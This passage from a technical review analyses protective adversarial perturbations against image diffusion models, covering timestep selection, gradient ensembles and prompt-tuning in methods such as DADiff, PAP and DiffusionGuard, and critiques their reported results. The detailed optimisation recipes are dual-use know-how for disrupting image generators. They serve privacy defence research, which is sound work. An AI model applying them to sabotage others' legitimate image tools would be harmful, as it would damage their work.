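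The middle fraction comes from the sampler, where it sets the weight of the predicted noise. The sum is larger at high timesteps, where amplification is strong, but $S(t)$ lowers the vulnerability at the very highest. Yu and colleagues find the peak near $0.8T$. On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the formula peaks nearer $t=750$ and stays within a few percent of its maximum from 700 to 800. At $t=100$, the vulnerability is only about a quarter of the maximum. Getting the square root wrong would move the peak only slightly, to just above 800.

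Yu and colleagues also ran a direct test, which is more convincing than the formula. They attacked one step at a time on three models, using 1,000 images for each: a latent diffusion model for inpainting, another for super-resolution, and SR3, a super-resolution model with 2,000 steps. The damage peaked near $0.8T$ in all three. They had fitted the stability and transfer curves only on the inpainting model, so the other two were a fair test of whether the peak generalizes.

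They then compared three policies: drawing timesteps uniformly, drawing them with probability proportional to $v(t)$, and always using the most vulnerable one. The table gives FID for inpainting 2,000 photographs of places, with a budget of 8/255 and 70 iterations. A higher FID means a stronger attack.

| Attack and choice of timestep | Thick masks | Medium masks | Thin masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.6 | 15.2 | 13.1 |
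| AdvDM, uniform | 18.4 | 20.2 | 15.6 |
| AdvDM, most vulnerable step | 22.9 | 22.8 | 19.8 |
| MFA, uniform | 33.4 | 32.2 | 26.3 |
| MFA, weighted | 44.9 | 41.8 | 28.2 |
| MFA, most vulnerable step | 52.5 | 46.8 | 29.1 |

The AdvDM rows are the most relevant to the choice of timestep because they keep the ordinary noise-prediction loss and change only the timestep at which the attacker computes it. SimAC does not include this comparison. The gain is smaller than for MFA but appears with every type of mask and in super-resolution.

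The best policy depends on how long the attack runs. With thick masks, the single step was slightly ahead after 10 iterations (FID 19.1 against 17.9) and clearly ahead after 70, but weighted sampling was ahead after 1,000 (63.4 against 59.2). This may be because repeating one timestep makes quick progress but gradually overfits to it, while sampling also does damage at steps that the single-step perturbation doesn't reach. The comparison omits uniform sampling at 1,000 iterations, so the weighting itself may matter less in a long attack than it appears to.

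### Why SimAC and MFA disagree

I think the conflict disappears once the two input paths are kept apart.

 

SimAC perturbs a picture, which the training script then mixes with noise. At $t=800$ on Stable Diffusion's schedule, this mixing scales both the perturbation and its gradient by 0.19. MFA perturbs a condition, which receives no added noise at any step, so this scaling doesn't apply. At high noise, the latent also contains so little information about the picture that the condition is almost the only source of it.

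The two perturbations also disrupt different processes. MFA's has to disrupt a sampling run, in which an error at $t=800$ passes through all the remaining steps. SimAC's has to disrupt customization, where training draws each timestep independently, so an error at one timestep isn't carried through the others. Amplification, the main reason for MFA's high peak, therefore has no direct counterpart in customization.

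This explanation is an inference from the two designs, since neither paper tests the other's setting. Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) come closest to testing it directly in *DeContext as Defense*. They studied FLUX.1-Kontext, an editing model whose transformer generates a new picture from noise while attending to a clean copy of the original, called the context image. They used the same photograph as the noisy target and the clean context, then measured the gradient of the training loss with respect to each. The context gradients were larger at high timesteps, and the target gradients were larger at low ones. This is the pattern we would expect from the two input paths, and here it appears within a single model.

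The measurement averages the size of the gradients over several samples for one example prompt, and it doesn't cover the damage to finished edits. Shen, Cui and Yang then attacked only timesteps from 980 to 1,000, for 800 iterations, with a loss that reduces the new picture's attention to the context image. Their gradient curves support attacking high timesteps on this path but can't establish that 990 is better than 800.

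### Is the first sampling step special for inpainting?

*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also attacks a clean condition, using only the first sampling step. It aims to prevent edits that keep a person's face and replace everything around it. Ordinary diffusion models produce coarse outlines first and details later, but Choi and colleagues found that an inpainting model shows fine facial features after a single step. They suggest that fine-tuning for inpainting teaches the model to copy the region it has to keep. This fits the explanation based on input paths, because at the first step the details can only come from the condition.

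Their attack maximizes the size of the first noise prediction,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\eta}\ \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_T,\,T,\,M,\,x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $x_T$ is pure noise and $M$ is the mask. Each update needs one denoiser call. (The printed update rule subtracts the gradient, which would minimize this loss; it should add it.)

The observation is believable, but it doesn't fully explain why the attack works. Before scoring an edit, Choi and colleagues paste the original face region back over the output, so a badly copied face doesn't lower the score by itself. The damage they measure is mostly in the surroundings. Perhaps the model draws the wrong scene because it no longer recognizes the face it should fit the scene around.

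Their comparison of losses doesn't show which timestep is best either. It compares the new loss at the first step with AdvDM's loss over the whole range, so both the loss and the timestep differ. In MFA's tests of one timestep at a time, the peak came at a lower timestep, near $0.8T$.

The attack works well in practice. With equal computing time and a budget of 16/255, the CLIP similarity between edits and their prompts fell from 30.15 to 26.55, compared with 27.89 for PhotoGuard. With masks shaped differently from the one used to compute the attack, it fell from 30.72 to 29.05, compared with 30.30 for PhotoGuard. Choi and colleagues say that 11 seconds of their method match 90 seconds of PhotoGuard, but this holds only for the new masks. With the original mask, their method needed about 45 seconds to match PhotoGuard's 90.

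The attack on one timestep still worked when the sampler visited different ones. With 25, 40 or 75 sampling steps instead of 50, the similarity stayed between 26.25 and 26.68.

Son, Lee and Woo (2024), in *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression*, also target inpainting and chose timesteps close to 720. They push the features in the denoiser's self-attention layers away from their typical values for the picture. They argue for attacking early because the first steps set the overall structure, whereas Choi and colleagues point to fine detail. Both reasons could hold for an inpainting model, which has to copy one region and invent the rest. Timestep 720 falls on the flat top of MFA's vulnerability curve.

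### A rule for choosing

The input path should decide the range of timesteps, and the number of iterations should decide how widely to sample within it.

| How the picture reaches the denoiser | Up to about 100 iterations | About 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed with noise, as in customization and SDEdit | Draw from low timesteps, such as those left by SimAC's search | Draw from a wider range, with smaller steps at high timesteps, as in DisDiff |
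| As a clean condition, as in inpainting | Use one timestep near $0.8T$ | Sample in proportion to $v(t)$ |

The bottom row is based on direct comparisons. The top row is less certain, because SimAC's results include the feature loss, and the advice to widen the range in a long attack is based on an analogy with MFA. For SDEdit, the attack should also use only timesteps below the one at which the edit starts.

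For attacks of between 100 and 1,000 iterations, or for a model with an unfamiliar noise schedule, a small version of Yu and colleagues' test is a better guide than either row. A protector can run a short attack at each of ten timesteps, use the perturbed pictures in the intended edit or customization, and compare the resulting images.

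## Combining gradients from several timesteps in one update

An attack can compute gradients at several timesteps and combine them before PGD takes the sign, instead of using one timestep per update. In the earlier example of a pixel that PGD moved the wrong way, the five gradients sum to −0.97, so PGD correctly darkens the pixel. The attack can process the timesteps one after another and keep only a running sum, so memory use hardly rises, but each extra timestep requires another forward and backward pass through the denoiser.

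### Two ways to build the ensemble

Li and colleagues spread a fixed number of timesteps over fewer updates:

1. Draw 100 timesteps at random and sort them.
2. Write the sorted list row by row into a grid with 5 rows and 20 columns. Each column is one group of five timesteps.
3. Draw one noise array for the picture and keep it for the whole attack.
4. Take the next group and encode the current picture. At each of the five timesteps, compute the gradient $g_j$ of the loss (here the cosine loss) with respect to the latent.
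5. Divide each gradient by its own standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and average the results: $g = \frac15\sum_j g_j/\sigma_j$.
6. Backpropagate $g$ through the encoder, move each pixel by 1/255 along the sign, and clip to the budget of 8/255.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until all 20 groups have had their turn.

The grid spreads every group across the whole range of timesteps. If the sorted timesteps were 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, the first column would hold 10, 210, 410, 610 and 810, and the last would hold 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000.

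DADiff, the method of Tang and colleagues, draws new timesteps for every update:

1. Divide the 1,000 timesteps into 25 segments of 40.
2. Draw one timestep from each segment, for example 17 from the segment 0–39 and 66 from the segment 40–79.
3. At each of the 25 timesteps, compute the pixel gradient of the noise-prediction loss and, separately, that of DADiff's attention loss.
4. Add up the 25 gradients of each loss.
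5. Divide each of the two sums by the total of its absolute values. Then add them, with a weight of 0.4 on the attention part.
6. Move each pixel by 0.005 along the sign and clip to the budget of 0.05.

DADiff makes six such updates in each of 50 rounds of ASPL, so there are 300 updates in total.

Drawing one timestep per segment is a standard technique called stratified sampling. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (Bettencourt, Wu et al., 2026) studies it for other uses of diffusion gradients. With equal segments, the average gradient stays unbiased and its variance is never higher than with the same number of independent draws. One of its tasks, estimating how much a training video influenced a model, resembles an attack because the input stays fixed while the timestep and noise vary. With 16 timesteps per video, stratified sampling raised the correlation with the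 full-budget ranking from 0.245 to 0.407.

As printed, DADiff's algorithm backpropagates to the pixels at every timestep. Because the encoder doesn't depend on the timestep, DADiff could get the same result by adding up the latent gradients first and running the encoder's backward pass once per loss.

### Why the order of summing and normalizing matters

Both methods normalize gradients, but only Li and colleagues' method does so before combining them across timesteps. Suppose a latent has three values, and its gradient is large at $t=100$ and small at $t=800$.

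| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $t=100$ | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| Gradient at $t=800$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Sum | 0.51 | −0.57 | 0.06 |
| Average after dividing each by its standard deviation | 0.72 | −0.15 | −0.57 |

The sum has the same signs as the gradient at $t=100$ alone, so the pass at $t=800$ was wasted. Dividing the sum by its total absolute value, 1.14, changes none of the signs. If each gradient is first divided by its own standard deviation (0.45 and 0.029), the sum's third value changes sign, because the gradient there is large relative to its standard deviation at $t=800$ and small at $t=100$.

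DADiff's normalization therefore balances its two losses against each other but doesn't balance the timesteps. In the idealized Gaussian case from earlier, where fine detail has a variance of 0.01, the five segments below $t=200$ supply about 85% of its total gradient size. The other 20 segments matter mostly for coarse structure. *PhaseBreak* (2026), which protects still pictures from being turned into videos, also averages its loss over timesteps before differentiating, so large gradients dominate there too.

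This domination may not be a flaw. The plain sum estimates the gradient of the average noise-prediction loss, which the customizer's training minimizes. Dividing each gradient by $\sigma_j$ weights the timesteps equally and so maximizes a differently weighted loss. A gradient at $t=999$ that is mostly rounding error would then count as much as an accurate one at $t=100$, and a gradient of exactly zero would cause a division by zero. A protector who normalizes first should drop timesteps whose gradients fall below some threshold.

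Sampling can also favour timesteps with large gradients without changing the objective. Bettencourt and colleagues draw these timesteps more often and divide each gradient by how much more often they draw its timestep. In text-to-3D generation, this cut the variance by about a fifth with one draw per rendered view, and by about an eighth with eight draws.

### What the ensembles gain and what they cost

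In DADiff's ablation, using 25 timesteps per update instead of one random timestep raised FDFR from 0.32 to 0.93. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) also tried 10 and 50 segments in *Anti-Customization Adversarial Examples Against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Multi-Element Collaboration*, the journal version of the DADiff paper. The scores are averages over 32 people and five prompts.

| Timesteps per update | Timestep evaluations in total | FDFR | ISM | FID |
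|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 373 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 433 |
| 25 | 7,500 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 465 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.00 | no faces | 498 |

Combining 10 timesteps gives most of the gain in FDFR, while FID keeps rising as more are added. A protector who only wants face detection to fail on the generated images could use 10 segments and make 60% fewer timestep evaluations.

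The number of updates stays at 300, so the ensemble with 25 segments uses 25 times as many evaluations as the baseline, and this extra computation alone could explain some of the gain. In the AdvDM tests described earlier, running 25 times as many iterations raised FID under Textual Inversion by 14%, compared with 25% for DADiff's ensemble. The experiments are too different to subtract one result from the other, but they suggest that extra computation probably accounts for more than a negligible part of the gain.

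DADiff takes 2,328 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A800, compared with 155.5 for Anti-DreamBooth. Ye and colleagues attribute the running time to computing the adversarial prompt vector and the attention losses. But they also report that 50 segments take about twice as long as 25. If the running time is nearly proportional to the number of segments, one-off steps such as computing the prompt vector must take little of it. The attention losses do make each timestep slower to compute, but the ensemble then repeats that computation 25 times.

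The gain also depends on the loss. With the plain noise-prediction loss, DADiff reached an FDFR of 0.59, assuming this run kept the 25 segments. Anti-DreamBooth, which uses the same loss with one timestep per update, reached 0.37 on the same average. The ensemble therefore seems to add about 0.22 to the FDFR with the plain loss and 0.61 with the complete one. With one timestep per update, the complete loss did no better than Anti-DreamBooth (0.32 against 0.37), so the extra losses seem to help only with the ensemble.

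Tang and colleagues also plot the loss during the attack. It fluctuates with one timestep per update and rises steadily with 25, which they take as a sign of better optimization. But the noise-prediction loss differs greatly between timesteps, so a curve plotted from one random timestep per update will fluctuate even if the perturbation improves steadily. Adding up 25 timesteps smooths the curve whether or not the perturbation is any better.

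Li and colleagues make a fairer comparison by keeping the number of denoiser gradients at 100. They compare 100 updates that use one timestep each with 20 updates that use five each. Both versions use fixed noise and the cosine loss, with SDEdit for editing.

| Edit strength | LPIPS, one timestep | LPIPS, groups of five | FID, one timestep | FID, groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.316 | 62.66 | 66.59 |
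| 0.2 | 0.371 | 0.380 | 73.77 | 79.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.432 | 0.439 | 91.79 | 99.46 |

FID rises by 6 to 8%. Grouping also saves time, because the attack needs 20 backward passes through the encoder instead of 100. But the FID gains could be due to chance, because at strength 0.3 they are smaller than the gaps between AdvDM and its two-part version. All three rows improve, but they are probably edits of the same protected pictures, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

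The reason for the gain is also unclear. If the 100 timesteps are spread evenly over the range, about 70 of them lie above $t=300$, at noise levels that an edit at strength 0.3 never reaches. Normalizing gives those timesteps most of the weight, which ought to weaken the attack. Perhaps their gradients push the latent in directions that also damage the edit at lower noise levels. Or perhaps the benefit comes from taking 20 steadier steps instead of 100 erratic ones, in which case a group of five timesteps below 300 should work even better.

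### Fixed or fresh noise

Fixed noise makes the updates steadier, but when all five timesteps share one noise array, their errors are probably correlated, so averaging the gradients removes less of the error specific to that draw. With independent noise at each timestep, averaging five equally noisy gradients would shrink the random part by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2.

The benefit of fixed noise varied with edit strength. Using it with the cosine loss changed FID by −0.3, +3.7 and +4.8 at the three strengths, compared with the cosine loss alone.

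A perturbation fitted to a few fixed noise draws can still work on others. *SPIN* draws its noise once, reuses it for all 20 updates and then tests the protection with new random seeds. It works from a single early denoising state, so it is an ensemble over noise draws, not timesteps. On InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions, one fixed draw gave an LPIPS of 0.685 between edits of the clean and protected images, compared with 0.195 for a random perturbation.

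*SPIN* can also average over several fixed draws. The table shows results for editing instructions that the attack had not used.

| Fixed noise draws | InstructPix2Pix, LPIPS | Seconds per picture | Stable Diffusion 3, LPIPS | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 5.6 | 0.570 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 7.4 | 0.572 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.554 | 10.6 | 0.570 | 16.0 |
| 8 | 0.553 | 21.0 | 0.583 | 27.1 |

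Using four noise draws instead of one helped on InstructPix2Pix but made no difference to LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 3. Four draws took less than twice as long as one because they share the encoder and the earlier denoising steps. A timestep ensemble can get the same variety without extra denoiser calls by fixing a different noise array for each timestep.

*PhaseBreak* shares noise differently, using the same noise for the clean and protected copies of a picture. When the loss compares the two copies, this removes differences that come only from the noise. An attack can do this and still draw fresh noise for each update.

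### When the timesteps disagree

If two timesteps push a pixel in opposite directions, their gradients partly cancel. Researchers who train one network on several tasks face the same problem, and one remedy is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient. If the inner product $\langle a,b\rangle$ of two gradients is negative, the method replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - \frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\|b\|^2}\,b ,$$

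which is perpendicular to $b$, so a small enough step along $a'$ no longer lowers the loss that $b$ is meant to raise. *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026) uses such a projection to protect faces. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) does too, after first normalizing the gradients of its three losses. In both, the conflict is between different losses, but the same formula could apply to timesteps.

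For a timestep ensemble, projection would probably add little. Projecting both gradients and adding the results gives

$$a'+b' = \Big(1+\frac{c}{\|a\|^2}\Big)a + \Big(1+\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}\Big)b, \qquad c = -\langle a,b\rangle > 0 ,$$

which is just a weighted sum that favours the smaller gradient. If $a$ has length 10, $b$ has length 1 and their inner product is −5, the weights are 1.05 and 6. If the two gradients have already been normalized to the same length, the weights are equal. The result then has exactly the same signs as $a+b$, so the projection has no effect on a PGD step. With three or more gradients the weights can differ, but the projection still only reweights them.

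It is also unclear how often gradients from different timesteps conflict. In the idealized Gaussian case, the gradient averaged over noise pushes every pattern further from its mean at every timestep, so the average gradients at any two timesteps have a positive inner product, even though their signs can differ at individual pixels. Conflict between the average gradients would have to come from differences between a trained denoiser and the ideal one.

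A negative inner product between gradients at two timesteps is weak evidence that they conflict if each gradient comes from a single noise draw. A Stable Diffusion latent for a 512 by 512 picture has 16,384 values, and two unrelated gradients with that many values typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.01 of zero, with either sign equally likely. To look for a real conflict, a protector should average the gradient over many noise draws at each timestep before comparing timesteps.

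Another way to avoid conflict between timesteps is to use the same target for all of them. Park and colleagues average a target direction over timesteps and noise draws, then use it for every update. Their protection was strong even though each update used only one random timestep and one noise draw. The shared direction may make successive updates add up without an ensemble, but they did not test this explanation separately.

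### What a fair comparison would need

The first two rows below are the published DADiff ablation. The other three would separate the effect of the ensemble from the effects of the other changes made with it.

| Run | Updates × timesteps per update | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One random timestep | 300 × 1 | Baseline |
| One timestep from each segment | 300 × 25 | Everything at once |
| One random timestep, longer attack | 7,500 × 1 | Extra computation |
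| Independent draws from the whole range | 300 × 25 | Segments |
| Segments, each gradient normalized before summing | 300 × 25 | Order of normalizing |

The longer single-timestep attack needs a smaller step size to be tested fairly. At 0.005 per update, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of the budget in ten updates, so most of the 7,500 updates would only push pixels back and forth. The attack should also keep the 50 rounds of surrogate training and make 150 updates in each, so that the surrogate trains for just as long.

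Random timesteps are a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their single-timestep version lacks both SimAC's selection of timesteps and DisDiff's variable step size. Adding these would show whether an ensemble still helps once the single timestep is well chosen. Redrawing the noise at every update, with nothing else changed, would test the effect of fixed noise. Each configuration also needs to be run with several random seeds.

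The comparison should measure the quality of the generated pictures rather than the variance of the gradient. When Bettencourt and colleagues trained a one-step image generator, reusing each generated image for 16 stratified draws cut the gradient's variance from 982 to 31, but the pictures were no better for the same training time.

They also usefully express efficiency as the computation the baseline needs divided by the computation the new method needs at equal variance. For an attack, equal FDFR would be a better standard. A protector would run the single-timestep attack at several lengths to find how many evaluations it needs to reach an FDFR of 0.93. If it needed 15,000, DADiff's 7,500 would halve the computation, but if it needed only 3,000, the ensemble would waste 4,500 evaluations.

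## Using prompt and image gradients together

DADiff computes an image perturbation in two stages, using gradients with respect to the prompt as well as the image. It first optimizes a prompt embedding until the denoiser fails on it, then uses that embedding as a target for the image attack. Two other methods, PAP and Anti-Diffusion, instead tune the prompt to describe the image better.

### Stage one: a prompt that makes the denoiser fail

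Tang and colleagues begin with the clean photographs, the pretrained weights and the encoded prompt $c$ for "a photo of sks person". Each update draws a random timestep and moves the encoded prompt in the direction that raises the noise-prediction loss:

$$c \leftarrow c + a\,\frac{\nabla_c L}{\|\nabla_c L\|_1}.$$

Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives every timestep the same total influence. Unlike taking the sign, as PGD does, it preserves the relative sizes of the entries. After 500 updates, the result is the adversarial prompt vector $c_{adv}$.

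In the paper's example pictures, a vector made from "a photo of a woman" stops producing anything meaningful after only 10 updates, so it disrupts a denoiser that receives it directly. But the protector publishes only the perturbed pictures, so the vector is useful only to the extent that it helps the image attack.

The step size is worth checking before reimplementing this stage. The paper gives only one for the attack, 0.005. In the formula as printed, the absolute changes in one update add up to 0.005, spread over 77 × 768 = 59,136 entries. Even 500 updates would change the average entry by at most 0.00004, while the entries are typically around 1 in size. Such a small change could hardly ruin a picture, so the code probably divides by the mean absolute value instead of the sum.

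DADiff computes the vector once, before training the surrogate. The vector stays fixed while the surrogate's weights change, so it may fit the surrogate less well later in training.

### Stage two: making the picture imitate the bad prompt

The image attack raises the noise-prediction loss under the normal prompt, as Anti-DreamBooth does, and adds two losses on the attention layers in the second half of the U-Net. The self-attention loss is the squared distance between each layer's outputs for the perturbed and clean images. Raising it disturbs how positions in the image relate to each other.

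The cross-attention loss is where the adversarial prompt vector comes in. If $f_j$ is the output of cross-attention layer $j$, the attack raises

$$L_{CA} = \sum_j \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta,\,c),\ f_j(x,\,c_{adv})\big).$$

In the paper's equation, the perturbed image with the normal prompt should produce the same features as the clean image with the adversarial vector. The overview instead uses the perturbed image in both cases. The equation is the better version to follow because its target stays fixed as the perturbation changes.

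The perturbation can't reach every such target. The picture affects only the attention weights, so each output vector is a weighted average of the normal prompt's value vectors. Suppose the prompt has two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is (−1, 0.5). The highest possible cosine similarity is 0.45, reached when all the attention is on the second token. Because stage one places no limit on the adversarial vector, its values may lie far from anything the normal prompt can produce. A less extreme vector might be a better target, but Tang and colleagues don't test one.

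DADiff gives its two attention losses equal weights, but one could still dominate. One uses a cosine, which always lies between −1 and 1, and the other uses a squared distance, which grows with the size of the features. DADiff normalizes the attention gradient only after adding the two losses, so this step doesn't correct any imbalance between them.

### How well DADiff protects faces

Tang and colleagues tested DADiff on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 16 people from each of the two face datasets, with four protected pictures per person. The customizer always trained with "a photo of sks person", the same prompt the protector used. The other prompts served only to generate pictures. The table gives FDFR.

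| Prompt for generation | Anti-DreamBooth | SimAC | DisDiff | DADiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, "a photo of sks person" | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGGFace2, "a dslr portrait of sks person" | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| VGGFace2, looking at a mirror | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| VGGFace2, at the Eiffel Tower | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| VGGFace2, sitting on a chair | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
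| CelebA-HQ, average of the same five | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The older methods protect well against the prompt they were built for but much less well against others, while DADiff's protection hardly weakens when the prompt changes. DADiff's lead is largest for the portrait prompt on VGGFace2. On CelebA-HQ it is much smaller, only about 0.1 over DisDiff.

The paper's summary of these results makes the older methods look worse than its detailed tables do. The summary reports averages over both datasets and all five prompts of 0.37 for Anti-DreamBooth, 0.26 for SimAC, 0.62 for DisDiff and 0.93 for DADiff. Averaging the detailed scores gives 0.49, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. The reason for the mismatch isn't clear. With 0.49 as the Anti-DreamBooth baseline, the earlier estimate of what the timestep ensemble adds to the plain noise-prediction loss shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10.

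The results also depend on the model version. When the protector and the customizer both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, the reported averages were 0.70 for SimAC, 0.70 for DisDiff and 0.72 for DADiff. DisDiff's own test on version 2.1 gave an FDFR of 0.95 for the portrait prompt on VGGFace2, compared with 0.20 in the test on version 1.5. DADiff's large lead may therefore be due as much to the older methods' poor performance on version 1.5 as to DADiff itself.

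DADiff is also weaker when the customizer trains differently than expected. If the customizer uses the keyword "asdf" instead of "sks", DADiff's FDFR for the portrait prompt drops to 0.25, though the other methods do worse (0.08 to 0.13). DADiff reaches 0.31 against LoRA and 0.38 against Textual Inversion, compared with 0.28 and 0.25 for DisDiff.

Ye and colleagues also tested 15 painting styles. With the expected keyword, DADiff had an FID of 637 and Anti-DreamBooth 555. With the changed keyword, the two were nearly equal, at 577 and 566. Their example pictures also suggest that the damage stays local, since a model customized on protected pictures still drew a landscape, a cat and a generic person normally.

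### Which loss does the work?

The loss ablation averages the scores over 32 people and five prompts.

| Losses in the image attack | FDFR | ISM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction | 0.59 | 0.09 | 430 |
| Both attention losses, without noise prediction | 0.22 | 0.23 | 356 |
| Noise prediction and cross-attention | 0.66 | 0.09 | 450 |
| Noise prediction and self-attention | 0.81 | 0.08 | 451 |
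| All of them | 0.93 | 0.06 | 465 |

The self-attention loss contributes the most, raising FDFR by 0.22 without the cross-attention loss and by 0.27 with it. The cross-attention loss adds 0.07 without self-attention and 0.12 with it. The adversarial prompt vector enters only through the cross-attention loss, so it accounts for at most the 0.12 gained by adding that loss to reach the final 0.93. Most of the improvement over the plain loss therefore comes from self-attention, which does not use the adversarial vector, rather than from combining prompt and image attacks.

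Ye and colleagues report an FDFR of 0.59 without attention losses, 0.92 when these losses have a weight of 0.1, 0.93 with the default weight of 0.4, and 1.00 with 0.8. It is odd that a weight of 0.1 raises the FDFR almost as much as the default does. If the two normalized gradients were unrelated and had Gaussian entries, a weight of 0.1 would change the sign of the update for only about 3% of pixel values, compared with 12% at 0.4. Small changes can accumulate over 300 updates, but the run without attention losses is worth repeating to see whether 0.59 is typical.

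### Does the adversarial vector matter?

The first paper on DADiff never replaced the adversarial vector with anything else. Ye and colleagues did so in the journal version:

| Target vector in the cross-attention loss | FDFR | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 430 |
| All zeros | 0.63 | 433 |
| Random Gaussian values | 0.69 | 422 |
| Adversarial prompt vector | 0.93 | 465 |

They conclude that the vector carries useful adversarial information. The table doesn't clearly support this, because its rows probably differ in more than the vector. The top row has no target vector and therefore no cross-attention loss, so it should match the earlier run with noise prediction and self-attention, which scored 0.81. But it scored 0.61, and its FID and BRISQUE are identical to those of the run with noise prediction alone.

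The control runs may also have left out self-attention. If so, they should be compared with the 0.66 from noise prediction and cross-attention with the adversarial vector, and a random vector does just as well, at 0.69. If the control runs kept self-attention, a random target lowers FDFR from 0.81 to 0.69 and the adversarial vector raises it to 0.93, which would be strong evidence for the vector. The matching scores support the first explanation, at least for the top row.

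Neither version of the paper tests an ordinary prompt as the target. Zeros and Gaussian noise are weak substitutes because no text encoder would produce them. All zeros also make the value vectors zero, so the target contains no information about the picture. A better control would use the encoding of an unrelated sentence, such as "a photo of a landscape", and keep everything else the same. If this control also reached 0.93, any wrong text would do, and the protector could skip the 500 updates. Another useful control is a random vector at the same distance from the normal prompt as the adversarial one, which would separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

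Ordinary prompts are easy to include in an image attack. Shen, Cui and Yang built a baseline attack on FLUX.1-Kontext that perturbs an image to raise the model's training loss, using a randomly drawn prompt for each gradient.

### Tuning the prompt to fit the picture

A protector who doesn't know the prompt wants the loss to be high for every prompt. For any prompt embedding $c$,

$$L(x+\delta,\,c)\ \ge\ \min_{c'} L(x+\delta,\,c').$$

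A perturbation that raises the right-hand side therefore raises a lower bound on the loss for every prompt. To find that bound, the protector has to tune the prompt to lower the loss. DADiff's adversarial vector instead approximates the prompt with the highest loss, which gives no lower bound on the loss for other prompts.

The argument assumes fixed weights, but customization changes them. It also requires the exact minimum of the loss, which a few gradient steps only approximate. Still, it gives a clear reason to tune the prompt to lower the loss, and two methods do so.

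Wan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Customized Diffusion Models*, call their method PAP. It works as follows:

1. Start from the encoding $c_0$ of a reference prompt, such as "a photo of sks person".
2. Take about 15 gradient steps that lower the noise-prediction loss on the picture. Call the result $c_x$.
3. Estimate how far other plausible prompts spread around $c_x$:

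$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\|c_0-c_x\|^2}{2\,\big(L(c_0)-L(c_x)\big)}.$$

4. For each PGD step, draw a timestep, fresh noise and a prompt embedding from a Gaussian with mean $c_x$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then change the picture to raise the loss.

The formula in step 3 treats the loss as a bowl with its lowest point at $c_x$. If the loss is much higher at $c_0$ than at $c_x$, the bowl is steep and PAP samples close to $c_x$.

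But independent noise across an embedding's 59,136 entries adds up, so a typical sample lies about $243\,\sigma$ from $c_x$. If the tuning lowers the loss by 1% of the squared length of the noise, or about 164, the reference prompt lies only $18\,\sigma$ from $c_x$. The samples are then about 13 times as far away as the one real prompt in the calculation. They resemble random noise around a tuned embedding more than other sentences a customizer might type.

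The ablation fits this view. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, FDFR on VGGFace2 was 0.64 and ISM was 0.38, compared with 0.67 and 0.34 with the estimated variance. Estimating the variance helps a little, but most of the protection doesn't depend on it.

Wan and colleagues tested PAP against DreamBooth and averaged the results over ten prompts. On CelebA-HQ, FID was 250 with PAP, 233 with Anti-DreamBooth and 124 without protection. The gain over Anti-DreamBooth was larger for paintings, with FID rising from 386 to 448. Increasing the tuning steps from 10 to 25 strengthened the protection, raising FID for paintings from 431 to 463. However, one cycle of the attack took 11.9 seconds with 25 steps, compared with 5.0 with 10 steps and 0.3 without tuning. As with DADiff, a fair test would give Anti-DreamBooth the same computing time.

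Despite its name, Prompt-Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation (PAP) still depends on the prompt it starts from. With an empty prompt, its FID on VGGFace2 was 232, almost the same as the 230 without protection, and it did worse than Anti-DreamBooth on all three datasets. Whoever protects a picture therefore still has to supply a rough description of it.

### Retuning the prompt as the picture changes

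The prompt that best fits the clean picture may not be the one that best fits the perturbed picture. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Diffusion*, therefore tune the prompt again in every round:

1. Tune the prompt embedding to lower the noise-prediction loss on the current picture.
2. Use PGD to raise that loss by changing the picture, and push the cross-attention maps towards zero.
3. Train the surrogate on the perturbed picture with the tuned embedding.

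The first round starts from an empty prompt, so the protector doesn't have to write one. The target in step 2 is impossible to reach because each position's attention weights add up to 1. The closest possible map spreads the weight evenly over all tokens, so in effect the loss makes every part of the picture attend equally to every word. The choice of target matters little, as FDFR was 0.62 with zeros, 0.58 with random noise and 0.59 with a diagonal pattern.

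Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison that DADiff lacks, with a fixed ordinary prompt, "a photo of a person", in place of the tuned one:

| Prompt in the attack | Attention loss | FDFR | ISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Tuned | No | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Fixed | Yes | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Tuned | Yes | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Tuning the prompt adds 0.02 to FDFR by itself, but 0.09 together with the attention loss. This makes sense because the attention loss attacks the link between words and picture, and a prompt that fits the picture strengthens that link. However, the differences are modest, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between runs.

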